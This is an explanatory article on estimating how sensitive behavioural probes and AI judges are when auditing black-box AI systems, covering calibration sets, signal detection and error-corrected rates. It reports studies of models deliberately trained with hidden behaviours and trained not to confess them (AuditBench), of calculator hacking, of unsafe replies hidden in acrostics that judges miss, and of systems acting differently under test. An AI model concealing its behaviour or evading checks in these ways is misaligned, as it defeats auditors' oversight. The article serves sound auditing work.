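# Accounting for probe sensitivity when auditing black-box AI systems

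## What a behavioural probe measures

An AI audit systematically checks an AI system against criteria fixed beforehand, such as a law, an industry standard or the developer's own description of its product. Many auditors work from the outside. They send the system inputs, read the outputs, and estimate how often it does something that matters, such as giving dangerous advice or favouring one political party. Their estimate depends on the system, but also on which tests they chose and how well they recognised the behaviour when it appeared. Accounting for a probe's sensitivity means working out how the testing affects the estimate before anyone compares it with another system's result, a developer's claim or a legal threshold. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025), a Stanford textbook, takes this view of AI evaluation in general, treating it as a problem of inference, whereas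 common practice is to collect a dataset, compute a score and publish it.

Suppose a regulator wants to know how often a companion chatbot gives harmful replies to people in distress. Its staff write 1,000 test conversations, send them to the chatbot and save the replies. A judge, either a trained person or a second language model working from written criteria, flags 12 of the replies as harmful. The Dutch data protection authority has examined such apps and found that they sometimes failed to refer users in a crisis to professional help, according to NL Times' *Dutch watchdog warns AI chatbots for mental health are unreliable and harmful*.

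The chatbot is the *target system*. A *behavioural probe* is the whole procedure that turns the chatbot's outputs into a number, made up of the test conversations, the sampling and the judge. The number is the *reading*, here 12 in 1,000, or 1.2%. (Researchers who study the inside of models use "probe" for a different instrument, a small classifier trained on a model's activations.) The regulator wants to know the *true rate*, which is how often the behaviour occurs in a stated population of uses, in this case real conversations between the chatbot and people in distress.

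A true rate exists only for a stated population. In October 2025 the same Dutch authority tested four chatbots as sources of voting advice. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025) reports that one of the same two parties came out on top in over 56% of cases. According to Firstpost, the authority built the test from voter profiles constructed with the help of established Dutch voting tools, so the 56% is a share of constructed profiles. The share among questions that Dutch voters actually typed could be higher or lower, since voters are not spread evenly over such profiles and do not phrase their questions as the authority did.

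### What an outside auditor has to work with

The regulator in the example has *black-box access*: it can only choose inputs and see outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) compares this to the position of anyone who types a question into ChatGPT. An auditor with this access can run fixed test sets, write attacks by hand or search automatically for inputs that cause failures. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) lists what the auditor cannot do, including inspecting the model's internal activations and fine-tuning the model to see whether a dormant ability comes back. The auditor also cannot examine a developer's input and output filters separately from the model, so the target system has to be the whole product.

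Auditors often have access only to a system's inputs and outputs because developers want to protect trade secrets, and because opening up a model and its data creates security and privacy risks. Auditors also have limited money and expertise to spend on deeper access. Casper and colleagues wrote that, as of the start of 2024, the publicly known voluntary outside audits of leading proprietary systems had relied mainly on inputs and outputs. They think this is too little for a rigorous audit. Cen and Alur see it as the minimum that every auditor should get, and note that an output obtained this way is evidence about the system itself, regardless of what is in its documentation. The weakness that matters most here, which Casper and colleagues identify, is that the results depend on how the auditor designs the inputs.

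### Where a behaviour gets lost

Suppose the true rate in the regulator's example is 4%, which the regulator does not know. The probe measured a rate of 1.2%. The missing cases may have been lost while the tests were running, when the auditor recorded the results, or when the judge read the record.

A test may fail to bring out a behaviour, whether or not the testers hope to see it. In October 2026 the Youth AI Safety Institute at Common Sense Media, an American watchdog organisation, published a test of ChatGPT for Teens that used more than 4,000 prompts. Among other things, the testers checked whether the product alerts a parent when a teenager writes about suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder. According to Indiana Public Media's *ChatGPT for Teens rated unacceptable risk* (2026), more than a dozen new accounts produced no alerts in sessions of up to an hour, while accounts with longer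 histories produced four. OpenAI replied that alerts can arrive only after a parent's account has been linked to the teenager's for three hours. Under that rule, a session within the first three hours cannot produce an alert, so it does not show whether the product alerts parents who linked their accounts earlier.

OpenAI's reply does not refute the finding. Common Sense Media stood by its report, answering that only some of its accounts fell inside the window. KJZZ's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) adds that the testers linked every account before starting any conversation, but this does not establish how many hours passed in between. How strongly the absence of alerts supports the finding depends on how many accounts were past the three-hour mark.

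Wording matters as much as account settings. In the transcripts that *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes, the harmful purpose was typically explicit in the plain version of a test, and the target refused at the first turn and kept refusing. The target complied when a more realistic version of the same scenario presented the harmful element as routine professional work. The researchers picked the transcripts where the difference was largest, so these show that the effect exists but not how large it is on average. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports no violations when the models acted as ordinary chatbots, but violations in scenarios that combined ambiguity, pressure to be useful and the authority to act.

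In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) provide the best measurement of a loss at this stage. They took real conversations with an earlier model, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and used the share of bad replies to predict the rate after release. Across 60 pairs of behaviour and release, the predictions correlated well with the later rates (0.91 on a logarithmic scale). But for one behaviour, called calculator hacking, they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.4 and later measured 35.2, a factor of 21. Both numbers came from the same grading procedure, so a weak grader is unlikely to explain the gap. They attribute most of it to the simulation, which did not reproduce the real environment faithfully enough. They had real traffic and access to the developer's own systems, so an outside auditor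 with hand-written prompts should not expect to do better.

A behaviour that the test elicits may still be missing from the record. A log may cut off long replies, or the auditor may pass only part of each conversation to the judge. Williams and colleagues had graders label only the last reply in each conversation, which suits the per-reply rate they wanted to measure. The same method would underestimate the share of conversations that contain a bad reply, because it misses those in which only earlier replies were bad. They also excluded conversations with file attachments for technical reasons, and they state that their rates describe the remaining traffic.

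A probe's result also depends on the scorer. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) compared seven safety judges on Chinese-language material and found that all seven missed most of the unsafe replies written as acrostics, where the initial letters of the lines carry the message. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that handle multi-turn transactions, the judge caught roughly a fifth of the known kinds of defect. It flagged nothing in one set of conversations, and the paper concludes that a 0% rate from such a judge puts no limit on the true rate unless people independently label some of the data.

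### From true rate to reading

These losses multiply. Suppose each of the 1,000 test conversations represents one real use, and the chatbot would do harm in 40 of those uses. The harm appears in half of the 40 corresponding tests, which is 20. The log records all 20, and the judge flags 60% of them, which is 12. The probe's overall sensitivity is therefore 0.5 × 1 × 0.6 = 0.3, and the measured harm rate is 1.2% instead of the actual 4%.

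Each factor applies only to the cases that remain after the previous stage. The 60% is the judge's detection rate on harmful replies that the tests produced and the log kept, and it could well be different for the 20 that never reached the judge. Published figures for a judge's accuracy cover only this last factor. An auditor who treated 0.6 as the sensitivity of the whole probe would estimate the true rate at 2%, half the actual rate. Even a perfect judge would raise the measured rate only to 2%, because the other 20 cases would still be missing.

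So far the judge has made no false accusations. To allow for them, two definitions are needed:

- *Sensitivity* is the probability that the probe reports the behaviour when it is present.
- *Specificity* is the probability that the probe reports nothing when the behaviour is absent.

The expected reading is then

reading = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

The first product is the share of cases that have the behaviour and are flagged. The second is the share that lack it but are flagged anyway, since 1 − specificity is the false alarm rate. If the regulator's probe has a specificity of 0.99, it flags about 10 of the 960 tests that stand for harmless uses. These false alarms and the 12 correct flags together give a reading of 2.16%.

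An equation of this kind is a *measurement model*, which gives the expected reading for any true behaviour. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the associated correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the equation for language models that grade other models' answers, and applies it only to the judge. The algebra also allows it to be used for a whole probe, provided that "present" then means present in the real use that the test represents.

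A behavioural probe can raise a false alarm in two ways. A judge can flag a harmless reply, or the test can provoke harm that the corresponding real use would never have produced. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* reports that its scenarios were stress tests and that its violation rates are higher than those of routine use. A test set made entirely of hard cases is good for finding out whether a system can fail, but it gives a poor estimate of how often the system fails in routine use.

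For the probe in the example, with a sensitivity of 0.3, the equation gives these readings:

| True rate | Reading, specificity 1 | Reading, specificity 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.00% |
| 0.5% | 0.15% | 1.15% |
| 4% | 1.20% | 2.16% |
| 20% | 6.00% | 6.80% |
| 100% | 30.00% | 30.00% |

In the right-hand column, the reading is too high when the true rate is 0.5% and too low when it is 4%. At a true rate of about 1.4%, misses and false alarms are equal in number, so the errors cancel. The expected reading always lies between 1% and 30%. *When Bayes goes bad* (2026) gives the general rule that the expected reading must lie between 1 − specificity and sensitivity, and adds that specificity accounts for most of the error when the true rate is low.

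This last point matters in practice because most behaviours that auditors worry about are rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) describes a case where 0.1% of items break a rule and the labelling model wrongly flags 0.1% of the compliant ones. About half of all its flags are then false. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, give an example from Meta in which two judges labelled the same 1,000 outputs, 83 of which were violations. One judge flagged 196 outputs and missed 20 of the violations, while the other flagged 116 and missed 36. A report based on the first judge would have put the violation rate near 20%, and a report based on the second near 12%, when the true rate was 8.3%.

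When false alarms are rare, the second product is close to zero and the reading becomes a floor for the true rate. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) applies the equation this way to its own judge, which rarely called an answer state-aligned when human raters disagreed but missed many answers that the raters did call state-aligned. The paper therefore presents its figure of 10.91% as "at least 10.91%". It reports a false-alarm rate of 1.5% or less. At 1.5%, the "at least" holds if the judge misses more than about one true case in eight. If it misses fewer, false alarms could push the figure above the true rate. The floor accounts only for the judge's errors, not for state-aligned behaviour that the prompts failed to elicit.

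### Other things called sensitivity

"Sensitivity" has other meanings in the same literature. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) measures the "sensitivity" of 13 judges, meaning how far a judge's verdict responds to new information in its context. A judge whose verdict changes with every change of wording is very sensitive in this sense, but can still miss most harmful replies. A *sensitivity analysis* varies an assumption to see how much the conclusion changes. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* includes one, which recomputes the error in the measured rate for a range of assumed judges.

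Random sampling error is the error most easily confused with a lack of sensitivity, since both make a reading differ from the truth. Williams and colleagues separate the two by splitting an audit's coverage into sample size and whether the auditing method is sensitive enough to find the misbehaviour in the sample. More queries reduce only the sampling error. If the regulator's probe makes no false alarms, 1,000 tests give a reading of 1.2% with a 95% margin of roughly 0.7 percentage points either way. With 100,000 tests, the margin shrinks to 0.07 points and the interval runs from about 1.13% to 1.27%, still well below the true rate of 4%.

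## Measuring a probe's sensitivity with known cases

To learn that its judge misses 40% of harmful replies, the regulator has to run the judge on replies whose correct label its staff already know. It cannot work this out from the readings alone, however many conversations it runs. Its staff need a *calibration set* of *positive controls*, which show the behaviour, and clean cases, which do not.

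Suppose the staff collect 100 replies that clinicians agree are harmful and 300 that they agree are harmless. The judge flags 60 of the harmful replies and 3 of the harmless ones, so its estimated sensitivity is 60% and its estimated specificity is 99%. Each estimate needs an interval. The Wilson interval, a common choice for proportions, always stays between 0 and 1 and works well with small counts. At 95% confidence, it is 50% to 69% for sensitivity and 97.1% to 99.7% for specificity. The specificity interval corresponds to a false alarm rate between 0.3% and 2.9%. When the behaviour is rare, this uncertainty matters more than the uncertainty about sensitivity.

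A perfect score needs a confidence interval too. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka, 2026) compared automatic detectors of agent behaviour with a human reviewer. One detector agreed with the reviewer in all 19 cases, but the exact 95% confidence interval for its agreement rate had a lower bound of 82.4%.

These formulas assume independent cases. Ten rewordings of one harmful reply are much closer to one case than to ten. In the same study, one set of 460 events came from at most 30 runs, because an agent stuck in a loop could call its calculator over a hundred times. Cases used to design a detector are also unsuitable for measuring it. Adeniji and colleagues revised one detector after reviewing its mistakes and then checked it on the same runs, so they treat its perfect agreement as an upper bound.

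### The threshold and the ability to discriminate

Many judges can give a score instead of a verdict, and the auditor then sets the score threshold for flagging a reply. A lower threshold flags more harmful replies but also more harmless ones. The regulator's 60% and 99% therefore describe its judge at one threshold.

Signal detection theory separates the setting from the underlying ability. It assumes, in its simplest form, that the scores of harmless and harmful replies follow two bell curves of equal width. *Discrimination*, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations. The *criterion*, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. With H for the share of positive controls flagged, F for the share of clean cases flagged, and z for the function that turns a proportion into a point on the standard normal curve,

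d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

For the regulator's judge, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.01) is −2.33, so d′ is 2.58 and c is 1.04. A positive c means the judge has a strict threshold for flagging a reply. The table below shows how results change with the threshold when d′ is fixed, for 1,000 saved replies, 20 of them harmful.

| Criterion c | Harmful replies flagged | Harmless replies flagged | Reading |
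|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 42% | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| 1.04 | 60% | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| 0.5 | 79% | 3.7% | 5.2% |
| 0 | 90% | 9.9% | 11.5% |

The replies and the judge's ability to tell them apart are the same in every row, but the reading varies by a factor of ten.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, applied this distinction to 44 open models. In their study, the detector is the model, which has to recognise whether a situation calls for action. (They use "sensitivity" for discrimination, not for the share of positive cases caught.) On an existing test of when to use a tool, two models had almost the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64. One rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while the other called it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't have. Two judges that differed in this way would have similar accuracy but would bias a reading in opposite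 directions.

To compare criteria across models, Dong and colleagues wrote 1,880 questions whose answers follow from a rule. For example, using a humidifier is wise in a very dry room and unwise in a dangerously wet one, so the same knowledge leads to opposite answers. Discrimination mostly rose with size within a model family, but the criterion did not follow the same pattern. Two releases of one 24-billion-parameter model fell on opposite sides of the correct threshold. The researchers could also move the criterion by itself. They altered four models' internal activations so that the models said yes more readily, then trained each original model to imitate its altered copy. This shifted the criterion towards acting in all four, with no statistically significant change in discrimination, although the data could not rule out a meaningful change for two of them.

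An apparent criterion can partly reflect a preference for one answer word. When Dong and colleagues reversed the question to ask whether using the tool would be a mistake, a preference for "No" accounted for most of the apparent reluctance in 4 of 16 models. An auditor can run the same check on a judge by asking whether a reply is harmful and, separately, whether it is acceptable.

### What counts as a positive control

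Clinically confirmed harmful replies are expensive to obtain. A cheaper method is to instruct a model to misbehave and treat all its replies as positive controls. In *Exposure is not manifestation*, Shin (2026) tested how this affects an evaluation, using 360 matched pairs of replies. One reply in each pair came from a prompt designed to induce flattery, emotional dependence or made-up memories of earlier conversations, and the other came from a neutral prompt. A separate judge model detected the intended trait in only 61.4% of the replies to the inducing prompts.

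Counting the remaining 39% as positives penalises a judge because it counts its correct negatives as misses. The large general-purpose model that Shin tested as a judge flagged 161 of the 225 replies labelled as showing a trait (72%) and 2 of the other 495. If all 360 induced replies count as positive, those 163 flags can cover at most 45% of them, so the same verdicts give an estimated sensitivity of 45% or less instead of 72%.

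The choice of label also changed which evaluator scored higher. Shin compared the judge with a small specialised model using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is chance). The small model was better at detecting whether an inducing prompt had been used (0.804 to 0.718), but the judge was better at detecting whether the trait had appeared (0.811 to 0.690). This reversal occurred only when the judge gave yes-or-no verdicts. When it gave a confidence score instead, it reached 0.834 on the first task, about level with the small model, and 0.958 on the second, far ahead of it. Shin tentatively suggests that the small model picks up traces of the inducing prompt. If so, it would be a poor tool for finding misbehaviour in ordinary use, where no such prompt exists.

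One automatic judge labeled whether the trait appeared, and Shin cautions that the large model's lead partly reflects agreement between two similar models. Auditors have the same problem when they let a model certify their controls. If the certifying model and the judge both miss a reply that shows the trait, it never enters the set of positives, so the estimated sensitivity is too high.

A positive control for a *judge* should be an output in which a trustworthy labeller has confirmed the behaviour. Such outputs test only the judge, which is one factor in the sensitivity of the whole probe. To measure the rest, an auditor needs a *system* known to show the behaviour in the uses of interest. The auditor must then keep the tests in which the behaviour didn't surface in the results, because the probe missed it in those tests.

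### Systems with planted behaviours

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) has the largest set of such systems among the studies discussed here. Its 56 systems are versions of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version flatters every user, another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic.

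The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which testers had observed it. The resulting models often admitted to the behaviour when asked, which would have made the audit unrealistically easy, so the researchers trained them not to confess. This training used either examples of good concealment alone or a method that also penalised confessions. Fourteen behaviours, two planting methods and two kinds of training against confession give the 56 models. The researchers then tested each model on 50 scenarios and confirmed that it showed its behaviour more strongly than the original Llama model.

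The auditor was an AI agent that questioned a model at length and then made ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right. The agent audited every model 16 times with each set of tools. Using the black-box techniques, the agent could write the first words of the model's reply, make the model write the user's next message, or have the model continue plain text outside the chat format.

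| What the agent could use besides ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| One of the three techniques, operated by the agent alone | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Replies begun for the model, with a helper model varying the inputs | 51.6% |
| Invented user messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Plain-text continuation, with a helper model | 58.0% |

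The techniques helped only when a second model generated many varied inputs for them. On its own, the agent never tried plain-text continuation in two thirds of the runs where it was available. A measured sensitivity therefore applies to the combination of a technique and its operator. These techniques also require control over the text format around a conversation, so 35.5% is the relevant figure for an auditor who can use only a product's chat window.

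The overall rates average over large differences between behaviours. The agent identified the habit of deferring to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs with Petri's reports, against 17 with chat alone. For a model that withholds information that could be used to harm animals, it succeeded in 37 runs with the reports and 60 with chat alone. The agent also sometimes missed a behaviour that was plain in its evidence. For example, Petri's summaries directly described one model's growing enthusiasm over a conversation, but the agent reported it as flattery.

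How the models were trained affected the success rate as much as which tool the auditor used. Averaged over all tools, including some that read a model's internals, success was 51.3% for models trained on documents and on examples of concealment, and 22.2% for models trained on conversations and penalised for confessing, even though both groups had the same 14 behaviours. An auditor who calibrated plain-text continuation only on the easiest group would have measured a success rate of 86.6%, but in the hardest group no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

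These percentages are hit rates without the matching false alarm rate that a measurement model needs, because every model in the suite has a planted behaviour and the agent always makes ten guesses. Adding models without a planted behaviour would not easily solve this. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that the original model had quirks of its own, so a guess scored as wrong may describe something real.

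### When the correct label is in doubt

An auditor can also plant a fault in a system's environment and see how the system responds. In their October 2026 audit of behaviour detectors, Adeniji and colleagues gave agents a calculator that returned a wrong result 15% of the time. They ran eight models through the same 500 arithmetic problems twice, for up to 1,000 runs per model. They knew which calculator results were wrong, so they could compare what happened with what the detectors recorded.

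One detector counted a model as verifying a result only if it repeated an earlier calculation, so it missed cases where a model corrected an error silently. If the calculator returned 29 when the answer was 30, for example, a model might carry on with 30 without calling the calculator again or mentioning the error, and the detector would record no check. Each model silently corrected between 10% and 85% of the faults whose outcome the researchers could determine. Lowering a threshold would not help, because the detector finds only repeated calls and these runs contain none.

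The same detector counted an agent stuck in a loop as verifying its work. It agreed with a human reviewer on 67 of 81 runs (83%), but a detector that never reported verification would have agreed on 93%, because the reviewer found none in 75 of the runs. The detector found 4 of the 6 real verifications and wrongly reported 12 among the other 75 runs, for a total of 16 where the reviewer counted 6. Its sensitivity is 67%, with an exact interval from 22% to 96%, and its specificity is 84%. The reviewer chose the runs and could see the automatic labels, so these figures may not hold for the rest of the runs.

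To test another detector, which flags silent corrections, the researchers had two annotators label cases without seeing its output. They drew 30 cases from the 1,020 that the detector had flagged and 30 from the 2,148 that it had not. Sampling equally from both groups is efficient when flags are scarce, provided the auditor weights the results afterwards. The first annotator could decide 24 of the unflagged cases and found 10 silent corrections among them, each of which represents about 90 in the full set. With this weighting, the first annotator's labels gave a sensitivity of 50%, and the second's gave 71%.

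Much of this disagreement is about how to define the behaviour. In 8 of the detector's 10 misses under the first annotator's labels, the model had repeated the calculation, which the detector's definition excludes. Excluding these 8 cases raises the estimate from 50% to 83%. The two annotators agreed on only 24 of the 42 cases that both could decide. No interval around 50% or 71% includes this uncertainty, and adding more cases would not remove it. People need to agree on what counts as the behaviour before anyone can estimate how often a probe finds it.

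### Choosing clean cases, and what 200 items can guarantee

Clean cases can distort an estimate as badly as poor positive controls can. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, studied how to tell whether a model saw a test's questions during training. Their probes use the probabilities a model assigns to words, which black-box access usually doesn't provide, but black-box probes have the same calibration problem.

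In six of their comparisons, the texts the model had seen and the texts it had not seen came from different sources. A simple classifier given only the texts, without the model's output, separated the two groups with an AUROC of about 0.95. A probe could therefore have appeared to detect exposure when it was detecting the topic. Dong and colleagues ran a similar check on their questions, and their word-based classifier scored 0.498, which is chance. A judge's task is to read the reply, so a sensible version of this check for a judge would try to predict the label from the prompt alone or from the reply's length.

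In a further experiment, Shihab and colleagues continued training a small model on 200 test questions and held back another 200. They measured each probe's *efficacy*, the gap between its average scores on seen and unseen items, divided by the spread of the unseen scores. This measure is related to d′ and is not a probability of detection. The estimates were 0.741 for questions seen word for word, 0.343 for questions with shuffled word order and 0.150 for answers alone, but their method's 95% confidence lower bound was zero in all three cases.

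The guarantee holds for any distribution of scores between 0 and 1, so its error margins are wide. With 200 items in each group, the method allows for an error of about 0.11 in each of the two averages, so the averages must differ by more than 0.22 before the bound rises above zero. Halving this required difference takes 800 items per group. A plain count of hits gives a tighter bound because its distribution is known. For example, 60 hits in 100 independent controls put the sensitivity above roughly 50% at the same confidence level.

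Shihab and colleagues repeated the experiment, this time comparing each trained model with a twin that had gone through the same extra training without the test questions. Word-for-word exposure, paraphrases and shuffled questions still left a clear signal. The signal for answers alone disappeared, showing that the earlier estimate had been misleading because the extra training itself had shifted the scores. The right clean control for a planted system is therefore one that went through everything except the planting.

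### From planted cases to natural ones

A sensitivity measured on planted cases is useful only if it also applies to misbehaviour that nobody planted. The studies above provide some evidence that it does. Dong and colleagues ranked models by discrimination on their humidifier-style questions, and this ranking agreed with the ranking on three of four outside tests in other domains. In three of Shihab and colleagues' well-matched comparisons, efficacy on one half of the data was within a factor of 1.35 of efficacy on the other half. This second result is weaker evidence because it covers only new cases of the same kind.

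The criterion did not carry over in the same way. A model's criterion on Dong and colleagues' questions was unrelated to its criterion on three of the outside tests, and the correlation on the fourth depended on three models. Sensitivity, meaning the share of real cases caught, depends on both discrimination and the criterion, so a judge can discriminate equally well on new material and still catch far fewer cases. In the regulator's example, raising the criterion c from 1.04 to 1.5 with discrimination unchanged would lower sensitivity from 60% to 42%.

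A probe's sensitivity also depends on how the behaviour arose. In AuditBench, the same 14 behaviours were more than twice as easy to find after one kind of training as after another. Shihab and colleagues' signal was strongest for exact text, weaker for paraphrases and weakest for shuffled words, though the paraphrase group was smaller. They advise against applying results from one form of exposure to another without validation. A behaviour used as a control can also disappear in a new setting. Three of Adeniji and colleagues' models re-ran between 41% and 70% of faulty calculations on arithmetic problems, but none on chemistry problems with the same calculator. Those models can therefore serve as positive controls for verification in arithmetic but not in chemistry.

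None of these results compares planted and natural cases of the same behaviour under matched conditions. Shihab and colleagues came closest, since their six mismatched comparisons used models' original training data, but the sources differed, which makes the comparison unreliable. It is also uncertain whether planted cases overstate or understate a probe's sensitivity. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that planted behaviours are easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely in training. But they trained their models to hide the planted behaviours, and many natural faults, such as flattery, are not concealed, so planted behaviours could also be harder to find. They say they do not know which of their training methods produces models most like future systems, and systems that act differently when tested make the problem harder still. It seems likely that planted cases usually overstate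 sensitivity, but the evidence here does not establish it.

An auditor with several types of control can at least test how stable the estimate is by calibrating on all but one type and predicting the probe's sensitivity on the one left out. Shin did this across the models that wrote the replies. If the predictions fail between types of planted case, the auditor has little reason to trust them for natural cases. Reporting the sensitivity for each type is also more informative than reporting an average, which depends on how many controls of each type the auditor built.

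People also tend to plant obvious cases, a weakness that graded controls address. Suppose the regulator's judge catches 95% of blatantly harmful replies, 60% of moderate ones and 20% of mild ones. If real harm is 10% blatant, 30% moderate and 60% mild, the judge's overall sensitivity is 0.095 + 0.18 + 0.12, or about 40%, compared with the 95% estimated by calibrating on blatant cases alone.

Strength does not always matter this much. Dong and colleagues graded how far each action would improve a situation, and no model reliably approved large improvements more often than small ones. The errors were just below the boundary, where models approved actions that left things no better about as often as helpful ones. All the questions at that level involved one kind of slight overshoot, so the pattern may not extend to other near misses. It is still a good reason to include near misses among the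 clean cases, because using only obviously harmless replies can make a judge's specificity look much better than it is.

To use a graded result, the regulator also needs to know how severe real cases are, which planted controls cannot show. The regulator could have people rate the severity of cases in a random sample of real conversations, if the developer or users will share them. Complaints are easier to get, but they probably over-represent the blatant cases that the judge already catches.

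## Correcting a measured rate for the probe's errors

The measurement equation predicts the reading from the true rate. An auditor has the reading and wants the true rate, so the equation has to be solved in the other direction. Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

reading = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

The last term is the share of outputs that the probe would flag in a system that never misbehaves. Subtracting it from both sides and dividing by the bracket gives

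true rate = (reading + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the *Rogan–Gladen estimator*, from Rogan and Gladen's 1978 paper on imperfect tests. The subtraction removes the expected false alarms, and the division makes up for the missed cases. The divisor, *Youden's J*, is the share of true cases flagged minus the share of clean cases flagged, so it is 1 for a perfect probe. A probe that flags both kinds equally often has a J of 0, and its readings cannot be corrected.

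Suppose a probe with a sensitivity of 0.80 measures a rate of 5%. If its specificity is 0.95, false alarms alone would produce that reading, and the corrected rate is 0%. At a specificity of 0.97 the corrected rate is 2.6%, and at 0.99 it is 5.1%. Sensitivity matters much less here. With specificity held at 0.99, raising sensitivity from 0.7 to 0.9 only lowers the corrected rate from 5.8% to 4.5%.

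At a specificity of 0.94, the formula gives −1.4%. A negative rate means the probe raised fewer flags than its false alarm rate predicts. That can happen by chance, or because the auditor measured specificity on clean cases that were harder than those in the audit. Auditors usually report zero, but a clearly negative result is a reason to recheck the calibration set.

The regulator's judge has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 99%, and it flags 22 of the 1,000 saved replies. The formula corrects this 2.2% to 2.0%, which is the share of saved replies that are harmful, not the 4% rate in real use.

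### How the calibration set widens the interval

The regulator knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity only from 100 harmful and 300 harmless replies, so the 2.0% carries their uncertainty as well as that of the 1,000 tests. Lee and colleagues give the combined standard error. Write r for the reading on n tests, t for the corrected rate, Se and Sp for sensitivity and specificity, m₁ for the number of positive calibration cases and m₀ for the number of clean ones. Then

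(standard error)² = [ r(1 − r)/n + (1 − t)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + t² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ ] / J²

For the regulator, the 95% margin is about 2.4 percentage points, so the interval runs from zero to roughly 4.5%. Uncertainty about specificity accounts for 58% of the variance, the limited number of tests for 40%, and uncertainty about sensitivity for less than 2%. Running the judge on unlimited test replies would only reduce the margin to 1.9 points. Increasing the number of clean calibration cases from 300 to 3,000 would reduce it to 1.7 points, enough to exclude zero.

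Lee and colleagues use a version of this interval that adds a few imaginary successes and failures to each count, which makes it more reliable in small samples. They simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, using 1,000 test items and 200 calibration items, and ran the simulation 10,000 times at each of 21 true rates. The corrected interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time at every rate tested. The ordinary interval around the raw reading almost never contained it, except near the few true rates where misses and false alarms cancel.

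The same formula shows how to divide a fixed number of labels. When sensitivity and specificity are both close to 1, the interval is shortest at about

m₀ / m₁ = (1/r − 1) × √[(1 − Sp) / (1 − Se)]

For the regulator this gives seven clean cases to every harmful one. Because its judge's sensitivity is not close to 1, minimising the variance directly gives a higher ratio, nearly ten to one. The exact ratio hardly matters, since 350 clean cases and 50 harmful ones would leave the margin at about 2.4 points, but an even split of the 400 labels would widen it to 2.8. The auditor doesn't know the error rates in advance, so Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot set, for example ten cases of each kind, and using the error rates estimated from it to divide the remaining labels.

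In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe Pinterest's daily measurement of the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. They too plan their validation budgets around the number of clean items, because estimating a small false alarm rate precisely takes many clean items.

Lee and colleagues extend the correction to judges that grade on a scale instead of answering yes or no. They replace sensitivity and specificity with a table of how often the judge gives each grade to items of each true grade. In a simulation with six grades and 1,000 items, a judge that gave middle grades too often put about 312 items in a grade where 250 belonged. The correction brought this down to about 265, but it also added noise, as such corrections usually do, and raised the standard error from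 2.4 items to 11.8.

### When people should label the outputs directly

An auditor who can get 400 expert labels could skip the calibration set and have the experts label 400 randomly chosen outputs from the audit. This would be the better choice for the regulator, because at a true share of 2%, a random sample of 400 gives a 95% margin of error of 1.4 points, compared with 2.4 for the corrected judge.

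Lee and colleagues work out how accurate a judge must be to reverse this, assuming that it can label unlimited outputs and that the calibration labels come from a random sample. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% for the corrected judge to beat direct labelling on the same budget at even one true rate. At 95%, the judge wins for true rates between about 6% and 94%, and at 99%, for rates between about 1% and 99%. A judge must therefore be extremely accurate to win when the behaviour is rare. The researchers also tested seven judges against this threshold using Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. None was accurate enough, although the strongest came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, which they present as an easier task.

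### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* combines the two approaches. People label a random subsample of the outputs, and the judge labels everything. The estimate starts from the human labels and adjusts them using the judge. In the refined version, called PPI++,

estimate = human rate in the subsample + λ × (judge's rate on all outputs − judge's rate in the subsample)

Suppose clinicians find 8 harmful replies among 400 drawn at random from the regulator's 1,000, a rate of 2.0%. The judge flags 2.5% of those 400 but only 2.2% of the whole set. The subsample therefore probably contained slightly more harmful replies than average, and the estimate should come down a little. The weight λ determines how far. The original method always sets λ to 1, while PPI++ uses the value that minimises the variance, which is about 0.54 for this judge. The estimate is 2.0% + 0.54 ×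 (2.2% − 2.5%), or about 1.8%, with a margin of roughly 1.2 points.

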